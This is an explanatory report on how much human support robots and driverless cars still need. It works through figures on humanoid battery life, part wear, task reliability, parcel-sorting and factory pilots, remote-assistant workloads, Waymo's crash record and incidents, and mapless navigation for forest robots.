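Arms have gained less than legs from this change. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine that robots are still stiff and heavy compared with people. Many compensate by moving slowly. He compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely by going very slowly. This is partly why Atlas moves fluidly through open space but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

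Roboticists disagree about how much of the problem is hardware. Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that anyone who blames hardware is making excuses, because today's robots are already very capable when a person controls them. The wheel-changing hands of 2013 support his view, since an operator could start nuts on their threads when the software couldn't. But in Liconti and colleagues' tests, an operator who had practised each task still could not reliably keep an object turning in the ORCA's fingers. A better control program might manage it, but a person was already in control, working without the sense of touch that people normally use.

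## How long can a robot work without a person?

Making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen, as the Economist article in Hindustan Times points out. Eventually the battery runs down, a part wears out, or the robot fails in a way it can't fix. A person then has to step in unless someone has automated the remedy.

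### Batteries

Figure's current humanoid, Figure 03, carries 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* claims that this lasts five hours. The robot's average power is therefore

2,300 Wh ÷ 5 h = 460 W

In practice, the robots seem to stop earlier. When Figure streamed a package-sorting test in May 2026, each robot handed over to another after three to four hours, according to VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện*. That is consistent with drawing 460 watts if a robot stops after four hours with a fifth of its charge left. Charging an empty battery at the maximum rate of 2 kilowatts takes at least 69 minutes, so one robot can work at most 81% of the time. A job that runs day and night therefore needs a second robot.

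A larger battery lasts longer, but the robot has to carry it. The extra weight matters more if the robot spends a larger share of its power on moving. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Battery Shipping Guidance* lists a 564 watt-hour battery for the four-legged robot Spot, which lasts about 90 minutes in typical use and 180 minutes with the robot switched on but its motors off. So Spot uses about 376 watts in typical use and 188 watts with its motors off, which means that roughly half of its energy in typical use goes to computers, sensors and other electronics.

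Suppose a humanoid divides its 460 watts the same way, and that its battery weighs 10 kg and the rest of it 50 kg. (The weights are illustrative.) Its run time is

T = eB / (P₀ + c(M + B))

where B is the battery's mass, e its energy per kilogram (230 Wh), P₀ the power for the electronics (230 W), M the mass of everything else and c the power needed to move each kilogram (about 3.8 W). The first 10 kg of battery gives five hours. A second 10 kg adds 4.2 hours, a third 3.6 and a fourth 3.1. Even an enormous battery could not last longer than e/c, or 60 hours. Real gains would shrink faster, because a robot with 40 kg of battery also needs stronger motors and a stronger frame, and does more damage when it falls.

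A robot on wheels can carry a heavy battery more easily than one on legs. Reflex Robotics puts the battery low in the wheeled base of its humanoid, where its weight helps keep the robot upright. According to Inc. Russia, the company claims more than 16 hours of work per charge, compared with two to three hours for two-legged robots. Some makers of two-legged robots claim longer than that, with Figure claiming five hours and 1X about four.

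UBTECH's Walker S2 swaps batteries instead. It carries two. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four of standing, the robot goes to a charging station, puts the empty battery in a slot to charge and fits a full one (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). The other battery keeps the robot switched on during the swap. UBTECH says a swap takes at most three minutes, so a robot that walks all day would lose only about 2% of its time, plus the trips to the station.

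A battery swap can also fail. A robot that walks around the clock would change batteries nearly 12 times a day, or about 4,300 times a year. If one swap in a thousand went wrong, somebody would have to rescue the robot about four times a year. If one in a hundred did, somebody would have to rescue it almost every week. Customers have so far done little to test UBTECH's claim of continuous operation. The research institute MERICS reports that the company's partnerships with large technology firms have not gone beyond pilots and concept tests.

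A robot that stays in one place can run on a cable. A robot changing a wheel at the roadside would need its battery, but half an hour's work at 460 watts uses only a tenth of Figure 03's charge. A charged robot would therefore have enough energy to change a wheel, though its battery would limit how many it could change before returning to a charger.

### Wear

Wires that run through a robot's joints bend with every movement and eventually break. Reflex wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends. If a joint bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day, it makes 28,800 bends a day, so a wire would reach the target after

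20,000,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 694 days

or not quite two years. This is Reflex's goal, not a measured lifetime. 1X says some wrist joints in its new hand have passed two million cycles under high loads, according to Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*. At the same pace, that would be 69 days of work, though the joints may well last longer than the test did.

A robot stops when its first essential part breaks, which is usually well before the average part would break. If a robot has 50 wires and each has a 1% chance of breaking within the 694 days, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A mechanic can prevent some of these failures by replacing parts early, but this also counts as human intervention.

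Engineers usually measure reliability as the mean time between failures, which is the total running time divided by the number of failures. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its humanoid robot ran for more than 1,250 hours with "minimal hardware failures", but doesn't give the number of failures, so the mean can't be calculated. Five failures would make it about 250 hours, or 25 ten-hour shifts, while twenty would make it about six shifts.

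Figure's account gives more detail about what broke. The forearm failed most often, because Figure had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space that also got hot. In Figure 03, the company removed the moving cables and the forearm circuit board that passed signals from the main computer to the wrist motors, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Finding such faults is a good reason to run robots in factories. It also suggests that no one will know how long a new model lasts until its own weak points show up in use.

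### How errors multiply

If the steps of a job are independent, a robot's chance of finishing it is the product of its success rates on each step. With a 99% success rate on each step, a robot would finish a 20-step job 82% of the time. With 95%, it would finish only 36% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.95% on each step (0.99^(1/20)), or about one failure in 2,000 steps.

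This is too harsh on a robot that can notice an error and try again. If p is the chance that a step works the first time, d is the chance that the robot notices a failed step and is still able to repeat it, and the robot gets one more try, the success rate per step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 95% and d = 90%, q is 99.3%, and the 20-step job succeeds 86% of the time instead of 36%. If the robot can notice and retry only half of its failed steps, the job succeeds 59% of the time. So a robot that is mediocre at each step but good at checking its work can finish the job more often than a more skilled robot that doesn't check.

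The formula for retries can overestimate the chance of success, though, because it assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. JPL's wheel-changing robot lost sight of its tool in shadows, and a second try in the same shadows might well have failed too. A robot can also put a socket back on a wheel nut after it slips off, but some errors, such as snapping a stud, rule out a second attempt.

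A test by Flexion Robotics suggests that better training can make a large difference. The company's Reflect v1.0 software ran a humanoid robot that fetched a package of snacks, using stairs and a lift, then unpacked the box and put the contents in a drawer. A vision-language model monitors progress, and after a failed grasp the robot can try again or make a new plan. In a 16-stage mission, the robot succeeded 38% of the time without reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, and 90% with it, according to Chip.pl's *Rewolucja w autonomii robotów humanoidalnych. AI osiąga 90% skuteczności w złożonych misjach* (2026).

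On the simple model, these results correspond to success rates of 94.1% and 99.3% per stage, so failures per stage fell by a factor of about nine. But Flexion ran the test itself and acknowledges that the software works only within a defined range of tasks.

Robots can also learn from people's corrections. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6, a version of the π0.6 model, on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections that operators made during those attempts. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. In the 20-step example, halving the failures per step from 5% to 2.5% would raise the success rate from 36% to 60%, which is still far too low for a robot to work alone.

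### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure 02 worked in the body shop of BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2025. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, three per cycle, for industrial robots to weld. Each part had to be within five millimetres of its correct position. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the robot ran for about 1,250 hours, handled more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of over 30,000 cars.

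BMW says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is only 25 weeks, so it can't have worked full shifts for all ten months. Figure AI mentions six months of daily running, which fits the hours much better.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, one for each car. At Figure's target of 84 seconds per cycle, that would take 700 of the robot's 1,250 hours. The robot may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the production line, working more slowly than the target or standing still after errors. Neither company has given a breakdown of the hours.

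Figure also aimed for the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to run without interventions, which it defined as a person pausing or resetting the robot. An average shift had about 240 cycles, so a robot that barely met the 99% target would load the fixture wrongly about twice a shift. Figure has published its targets but not how often the robot met them. It refers to "every intervention logged", so there were some interventions.

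BMW chose the body shop for the robot because the area was already highly automated, and transport robots delivered nearly all the material to the line, according to BMW Group. Besides the safety barriers, BMW needed better 5G coverage to keep the robot running continuously and reliably, as Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives* explains. These additions cost far less than rebuilding a factory, but even a robot shaped like a person needed changes to a workplace that people already used.

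The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can do one narrow job in a prepared factory for months with human help. Figure 03's next job at Spartanburg will be less orderly. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, it will pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them.

### Sorting parcels

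Parcel sorting suits robots because a dropped parcel does little harm and another arrives seconds later. In Figure's streamed test, the robots turned packages so that the barcode faced down on a conveyor belt. They handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, close to the three seconds that the company says a person takes. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that Brett Adcock claimed there were no failures in that time, although the robots dropped or misplaced some packages.

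A team of robots shared the 200 hours of work, so no single robot worked for that long. heise online counts three robots, but press reports together name five (Bob, Frank, Gary, Jim and Rose). If five robots shared the work equally, each worked for 40 hours. Figure says a faulty robot can leave for maintenance while another takes over, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. The line could therefore keep running even if individual robots broke down, which is useful to a customer but makes it hard to tell how reliable each robot is.

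Figure ran the test in its own building, and the belt kept recirculating the same packages, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. TechRadar reported after the first eight hours that some viewers doubted the stream was fully real.

A more realistic test is China Post's mail centre in Hangzhou, which uses 45 M7 robots from the Beijing company ROBOTERA. The robots have arms and hands but a base instead of legs. They pick up small parcels, turn and scan them, remove those with odd shapes and put the rest on the feed line of an automatic sorter. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* gives ROBOTERA's figure of more than 1,500 parcels an hour for each robot. The company says the robots can run for 24 hours on batteries or mains power, and that the production line needs no alterations.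 However, the line already had sorters, scanners and driverless carts.

An earlier VietNamNet article, *45 robot hình người Trung Quốc xử lý 1.200 bưu kiện*, reports that the robots started at 500 to 600 parcels an hour and later reached about 1,200 in dedicated tests, with an accuracy above 90%. It also reports ROBOTERA's warning that the whole fleet might not sustain this day and night. If accuracy means the share of parcels handled correctly, 90% at 1,200 an hour would leave each robot making 120 mistakes an hour, or two a minute. The robots may correct many of these themselves. Chip.pl points out that nobody has explained what the 90% measures or how often workers have to step in, so we can't tell from these figures how long the robots work alone.

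Speeds also differ between reports. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* reports that eight humanoids on trial at a Guangzhou mail centre in August 2026 were feeding 800 parcels an hour, apparently each. The goal was 1,600 by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match a person. In November, ROBOTERA (2026) claimed an average of more than 1,500 since its own pilot began in Guangzhou in March, and said its robots were working in 11 postal hubs in Guangdong province. The two reports may describe different robots, or the company's average may leave out slow periods. ROBOTERA also says the robots free workers for jobs such as robot maintenance and quality control, so by its own account people still look after the machines.

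At these speeds, parts wear out fast. A robot that handled 1,500 parcels an hour around the clock would make 36,000 grips a day. In 28 days it would reach a million grips, the rated life of the Sharpa Wave, the $50,000 hand described earlier. The M7's hands may last longer, and its buyers can choose simpler grippers, but replacing a robot's hands every month could cancel out much of the saving in wages.

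### How many robots can one person help?

Two customers of Physical Intelligence have published the share of time their robots work without help, and a post by Physical Intelligence (2026) describes their work with π0.6. Weave Robotics has robots folding clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when the result isn't good enough. These robots worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reports 96.4% autonomy over one full shift, and RoboHorizon gives its speed as 165 items an hour.

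Both companies measured their own robots, and Ultra chose which shift to publish. Even so, the robots handled real orders and customers' clothes, and did much better than Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes. The results aren't directly comparable, because a robot can work autonomously 92% of the time and still need help with most loads. The robots had also learned from these particular jobs. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's general training, interventions per load fell by half and repeated missed grasps by 42%.

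Weave's home version, which stands still and plugs into the wall, takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. If it is also 92% autonomous, a person controls it for about two to seven minutes per load. The percentage doesn't show whether that time is one long intervention or dozens of ten-second corrections.

A robot that needs a person 8% of the time works alone for the other 92%. One helper could cover 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 such robots if their calls for help came one after another, or almost 28 robots at Ultra's 96.4%. In practice, calls come at random and overlap. With 12 robots that each need help 8% of the time, at least two need it at once about a quarter of the time, even if there are enough helpers to answer every call immediately. With only one helper, the second robot has to wait, and others may join the queue.

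The table shows a standard queueing calculation for robots that are 92% autonomous. The calculation assumes that calls for help come at random, that the time needed to help varies, and that one person answers the calls one at a time.

| Robots per helper | Share of time each robot works | Share of time the helper is busy | Average number of robots waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 8% | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 31% | 0.1 |
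| 8 | 86% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 79% | 82% | 1.7 |

Eight robots per helper is a reasonable number on these assumptions, since each robot loses only about 6% of its time to waiting. With 12, the robots stand idle more often, and the helper gets little rest. Adding more would hardly help, because one person can keep at most 11.5 robots working on average.

The helper also needs time to understand each problem. A parcel-picking system from Plus One Robotics typically gets an answer from a remote person within seconds, according to Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing*. But if the helper spends five seconds looking at the camera images before a ten-second correction, the theoretical maximum falls from 12.5 robots per helper to fewer than nine. Calls can come in clusters, for example when a laundry receives a batch of unusual clothes or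 the network fails at a whole site.

A company with many robots can reduce the wait for help by having a group of helpers answer calls from all of them, because the helpers are unlikely to all be busy at once. Reflex employs remote operators in countries with lower wages, and one operator can watch several robots. But remote helpers can't replace a broken wire or pick up a shirt that has fallen out of the robot's reach. Laundromats and warehouses usually have someone on site who can do these jobs.

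## How much human support does a driverless car need?

A laundry robot usually has someone nearby who can pick up a fallen shirt, but a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, works in traffic and may be miles from the nearest employee when something goes wrong. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides each week. Bloomberg's estimates for each city in September, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco.

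Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five of its areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California's regulator publishes more detail than Waymo does. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. But over the third quarter, the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles.

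### Finding its place and choosing a path

A driverless car runs the same kind of loop as the robot arm that reached for a cup. It must first work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, and a traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. So Waymo's cars also compare what their sensors detect with a stored map of kerbs, poles and buildings.

The software combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one. If the estimates are x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ that are independent of each other, the best combination is

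x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the satellites put the car 3 metres from the kerb, give or take 2 metres, and the map puts it 1.5 metres away, give or take 10 centimetres. (These numbers, and those in the next example, are illustrative.) The weights are 0.25 and 100, so the combined estimate is just over 1.50 metres. The satellite reading hardly affects the estimate, but it still helps find the right part of the map.

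Next the software has to predict what everyone else will do. It usually gives each road user several possible paths, each with a probability. Then it compares its own options by their expected cost:

cost of a path = delay + Σ pᵢ × harmᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each thing that could go wrong on that path and harmᵢ is how bad it would be.

For example, a car is behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Overtaking now would save six seconds, but there is a 1% chance that the cyclist will swing out into the car's path. If the programmers treat a collision as equal to 100,000 seconds of delay, the risk in overtaking is equivalent to a delay of 1,000 seconds. Waiting takes only six, so the car waits. It repeats the calculation many times a second, and overtakes once the cyclist has passed the van and the risk has dropped below 0.006%. In recent systems, neural networks learn much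 of this from recorded driving, so nobody may have chosen a single number for how bad a collision is.

### Where the car may drive

A driverless car has to stay within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker has approved it to drive in, and stop safely if a change such as thick fog takes it outside them. Waymo's service areas still cover only about 4,500 square kilometres, or roughly 0.05% of the land area of the United States. That total adds October's expansions to Bloomberg's estimates for 12 areas, which come to at least 3,850 square kilometres. Because these areas are in big cities, a much larger share of Americans live in them, but a person with a driving licence can use almost any road in the country.

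A company can also shrink the domain in which its cars drive. Hubbard reports that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them at the end of July. It kept carrying passengers on other streets, though its weekly rides in California in July and August were about 9% below June's level.

Widening the domain in which driverless cars operate takes years, even for a company with working software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. People thought they could extrapolate to when it would reach 99.99%, but that date turned out to be very hard to predict. Lee expects it to be years more before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build factories and get permission from regulators.

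### Waymo's lidar and Tesla's cameras

A camera can read signs and traffic lights, but it doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar does, by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. If a reflection arrives t seconds after the pulse left, the object is at a distance of

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. Lidar works in the dark, but heavy rain and fog scatter its light. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and also reveal how fast an object is moving, though they give a much coarser picture.

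Waymo uses all three sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness, and it maps an area in detail before offering rides there. The map shows where to expect lanes, kerbs and signals, which leaves more of the software's computing power for things that move. It also helps when road markings have worn away. But somebody has to keep the map up to date, and the car still has to detect when roadworks have changed the street since the last survey.

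Tesla relies on cameras and does less mapping. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive by sight on roads designed for it, and that extra sensors can make a car less safe when their readings conflict with the cameras'. Cameras are also cheap, and millions of customers' cars already have them, so Tesla can collect recordings from places where it has no taxis.

The argument about eyes is not very strong, because people also have human brains to interpret what they see. Cost is a better argument, because if cameras turn out to be good enough, Tesla could open new areas faster and with less human work than Waymo. Waymo has the better evidence so far, since its crash record covers hundreds of millions of miles. But that record is evidence for its whole system, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from lidar and how much from maps, careful maintenance or the choice of cities.

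### What remote assistants do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that its specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania can give a lorry information or advice but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it has to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo said in its reply that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time. Roughly half are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. The overseas staff became a political issue after the company's chief safety officer mentioned them at a Senate hearing (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

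The assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to whichever assistant is free. The assistant might check whether a passenger has left a mess, or suggest a path round an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and the exchange usually lasts seconds.

A smaller Waymo group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with crashes, the police and towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped car. Its tool for getting a car out of the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road makes the car creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training.

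Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph if it is stopped or nearly stopped when they take over. Tesla says in its reply that this avoids waiting for a first responder or an employee to come and move the car.

The speed limit makes sense given the signal delay. A signal between a Waymo car and the Philippines typically takes a quarter of a second each way. If somebody there were steering, the car would respond to what the road looked like half a second earlier. In that time it would travel almost seven metres at 30 mph and about two at 10 mph. Waymo has never used remote driving on public roads, and says remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than giving advice.

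Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often people help their cars, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). California's data have since given a partial answer for Waymo. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles and about four times per 100 rides.

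Assuming a stop takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time and the cars average 15 mph, a car needs help for about 0.06% of its driving time. The laundry robots in the previous section needed help 8% of the time, over 100 times as much. At the same number of stops per mile, Waymo's four million miles a week in February would mean fewer than two stops an hour for each assistant on duty, or less than a minute of work.

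The assistants are surely busier than that, because they also handle requests from cars that haven't stopped, though Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of all requests before anyone replies. The rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, but Waymo told the senator that it had fallen substantially over time and would keep falling.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

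American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car failed to do so after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Senator Markey's office cites the case in questioning the industry's assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice.

This criticism is fair. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it asks for help when its interpretation of a scene is uncertain, so it may have no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The senator's report also raises the longer delay to the Philippines as a possible cause. People take several seconds to answer, so an extra tenth of a second seems less important than whether the assistant recognises an American school bus and can see it clearly.

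Federal safety investigators also looked into the incidents with the buses, and Waymo announced a recall in December 2025. A recall of driverless cars is often just a software update sent to the whole fleet over the mobile network. Earlier in 2025, Waymo had recalled the software in 1,212 cars because of collisions with gates and chains. Federal investigators opened another case in January 2026, after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

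A software fault can affect every car in the fleet at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby. But a correction also reaches every car, and there is no comparable way to correct all of a city's taxi drivers.

### The people in the depot

Waymo needs about 290 full-time employees to keep 70 assistants on duty day and night (70 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per employee), before counting holidays. That is about one employee for every ten cars.

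More people probably work in the depots. Waymo mentions in its reply hundreds of jobs in the cities it serves, including mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and drivers who test the technology. Its cars averaged 190 miles a day according to its February figures, which would take nearly 60 kilowatt-hours per car at the typical consumption of an electric car. To supply this, Waymo has to build depots with chargers, which rely on the electricity grid.

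An ordinary taxi driven 190 miles a day at 15 mph would be on the road for almost 13 hours, roughly enough work for more than two full-time drivers. If "hundreds" means 300 local jobs in each of the six cities Waymo served in February, that is 1,800 people for 3,000 cars. Adding the remote assistants brings the total to about 0.7 workers per car. The real number could easily be twice or half that, and this estimate leaves out the engineers. Ordinary taxis also need mechanics and cleaning, though drivers often do the cleaning.

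On these assumptions, a driverless taxi needs less labour than one with a driver, but it still needs a great deal. Most of the remaining work is physical, so better driving software wouldn't remove it. A car can drive itself to the depot, but people there have to retrieve lost phones and change worn tyres.

### How safe are the cars?

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The numbers in the table come from Waymo, and the expected numbers are calculated from its published reductions.

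| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The company did the analysis itself, but scientific journals have peer-reviewed its methods, and anyone can download the data. The crashes come from reports that federal rules require it to file. A crash counts regardless of who was at fault, as long as something touched the Waymo and the Waymo wasn't legally parked.

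The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

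The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people, and old cars with few safety features. Comparing robotaxis with this average is the right way to judge what happens when they replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far such people drive to calculate their crash rate.

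Injuries fell least in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, 48% fewer than expected, compared with a 96% reduction for crashes at junctions. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of its injury crashes, and they may be hard to reduce while people drive the other cars, because a careful driver can't do much about being hit from behind.

Understanding AI, a newsletter that follows the industry, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a wheel coming off, not a software error. A driverless car has no driver to notice a strange vibration, so somebody has to check its wheels.

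The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which the table combines with serious injuries. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and around 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.25 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about 3.4 deaths. This is only a rough guide, since Waymo's cars work in cities and the company rightly warns against relying on national averages. If there had been two deaths in crashes involving its cars, the 95% confidence range would run from about 0.2 to 7.2 deaths, so the true rate could be far below the human one or twice as high. Waymo would need roughly two billion miles to show reliably that its cars halved the death rate.

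Such a large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely. But a rare fault could cause a few terrible crashes without first having much effect on the injury figures. The results also apply only to the places where the cars have driven, which are urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo now also carries passengers.

### When the traffic lights went out

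On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

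The average workload is a poor guide to what happens in an emergency like this. If 350 cars send a request at the same moment, and each takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants need five rounds to answer them all. The last cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at their requests, and by then the first ones may have reached another dark junction. A stopped car can also block others, which then send requests of their own.

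Human drivers got through the same dark traffic signals without remote help. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross intersections with fewer requests for help. That should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a large fire might cause hundreds of cars to request help at once for a different reason. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so the practical solution is for the cars to need less advice, or at least to wait somewhere out of the way.

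### An open door

A robotaxi can't leave if a passenger forgets to shut the door. The doors on Waymo's Jaguars have no motors, so a remote assistant can't close them. In early 2026 the company confirmed that it was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to go and close them; one driver was offered about $11.

One open door can take a driverless car worth tens of thousands of dollars out of service if the car can't close it. This is easy to solve with a motor, and Waymo has said that its future cars will close their own doors. But human drivers also do other small jobs that nobody thought of as part of driving. A taxi driver wipes a dirty camera, moves a fallen branch and tells a passenger that their coat is caught in the door. Engineers can automate many of these tasks one at a time, once they find out about them.

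### A lorry on the hard shoulder

A driverless lorry that breaks down on an American highway has nobody on board to set out the warning devices that federal rules require. A driver has ten minutes to put out three of them, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the lorry.

Aurora and Waymo, which was also working on lorries then, applied in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in December 2024 because the companies hadn't shown that lights would be as safe, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the regulator granted a temporary waiver.

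Both sides had a point. A triangle 200 feet behind the lorry gives a driver at 65 mph about two extra seconds of warning, and on a bend or just over a hill it may be visible before the lorry is. Lights fixed to the lorry can't do that, but they come on immediately, and no one has to walk along a busy highway to place them.

The lorry would also be unable to change a wheel, but human lorry drivers usually call a roadside service for a burst tyre anyway. A mechanic then brings a heavy jack and a new tyre. A robotaxi with a puncture would need a mechanic too, whereas many car drivers could have fitted a spare themselves. Both repairs depend on having a crew within reach, which is easier to arrange on one busy route between two cities than across a whole country.

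### Snow, floods and lost signals

The cities in Waymo's crash record get hardly any snow, so the record gives no evidence about driving in it. Snow hides lane markings and changes the shape of the kerbs that the car compares with its map. It also makes stopping much harder. The braking distance is

d = v² / 2μg

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 mph a car needs about 13 metres on dry tarmac (μ = 0.7) and 46 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). Software can allow for this if it can tell how slippery the road is, but it has to judge that before braking. Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September 2026 with only dozens of cars, should provide some evidence during the winter.

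Flooding is difficult for driverless cars because their sensors can detect the surface of the water but usually not its depth. Waymo has dealt with this partly by pausing service, as it did in San Francisco during a flash-flood warning on Christmas Day 2025. This is sensible for a taxi company, but the cars may be unavailable just when people need to get away. The company also has to rely on weather forecasters to say when the roads are dangerous.

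Waymo's cars drive themselves only in mapped areas, even in good weather. Tesla's approach should work better on unfamiliar streets because it needs less mapping in advance, but Tesla still limits where its taxis operate.

Losing the mobile network has a less immediate effect. The driving software runs on computers in the car, so a Waymo that loses its connection can carry on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. It then has to wait there, unable to receive advice or report a fault to the depot. If the signal doesn't come back, somebody has to fetch it.

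## What can robots do on unprepared ground?

Unlike a robotaxi, a robot in a forest or a mine may start without a signal or map, and nobody has checked the ground ahead of it.

### Finding the way without a map

Such a robot makes its own map as it goes, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It uses the movement of its joints, its motion sensors and the change between successive laser scans to estimate how far it has moved. It adds the trees or walls it can now detect to the map, then uses the map to correct its estimate of its position after the next move.

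Errors build up because each position depends on the one before. A robot that misjudges its heading by two degrees and walks 100 metres ends up 3.5 metres to one side of where it should be (100 × sin 2°). It can remove much of this error when it recognises a place it passed earlier. Suppose it walks a 200-metre loop and its estimate puts the end two metres from the start, but the laser scan shows that it is back at the same tree. If errors were equally likely all the way round, the software shifts each point on the route by

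correction = mismatch × distance walked so far ÷ length of the loop

so the halfway point moves by one metre. A robot that keeps going and never returns to a familiar place gets no such correction.

*DigiForest* (2026) describes a forestry project in which a four-legged robot, ANYmal, surveys trees this way. One program plans a route through the whole plot. A second steers the robot round the trunks and keeps it from getting stuck behind them. The second program passes a speed and a direction to a third, which moves the legs.

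### Choosing where to step

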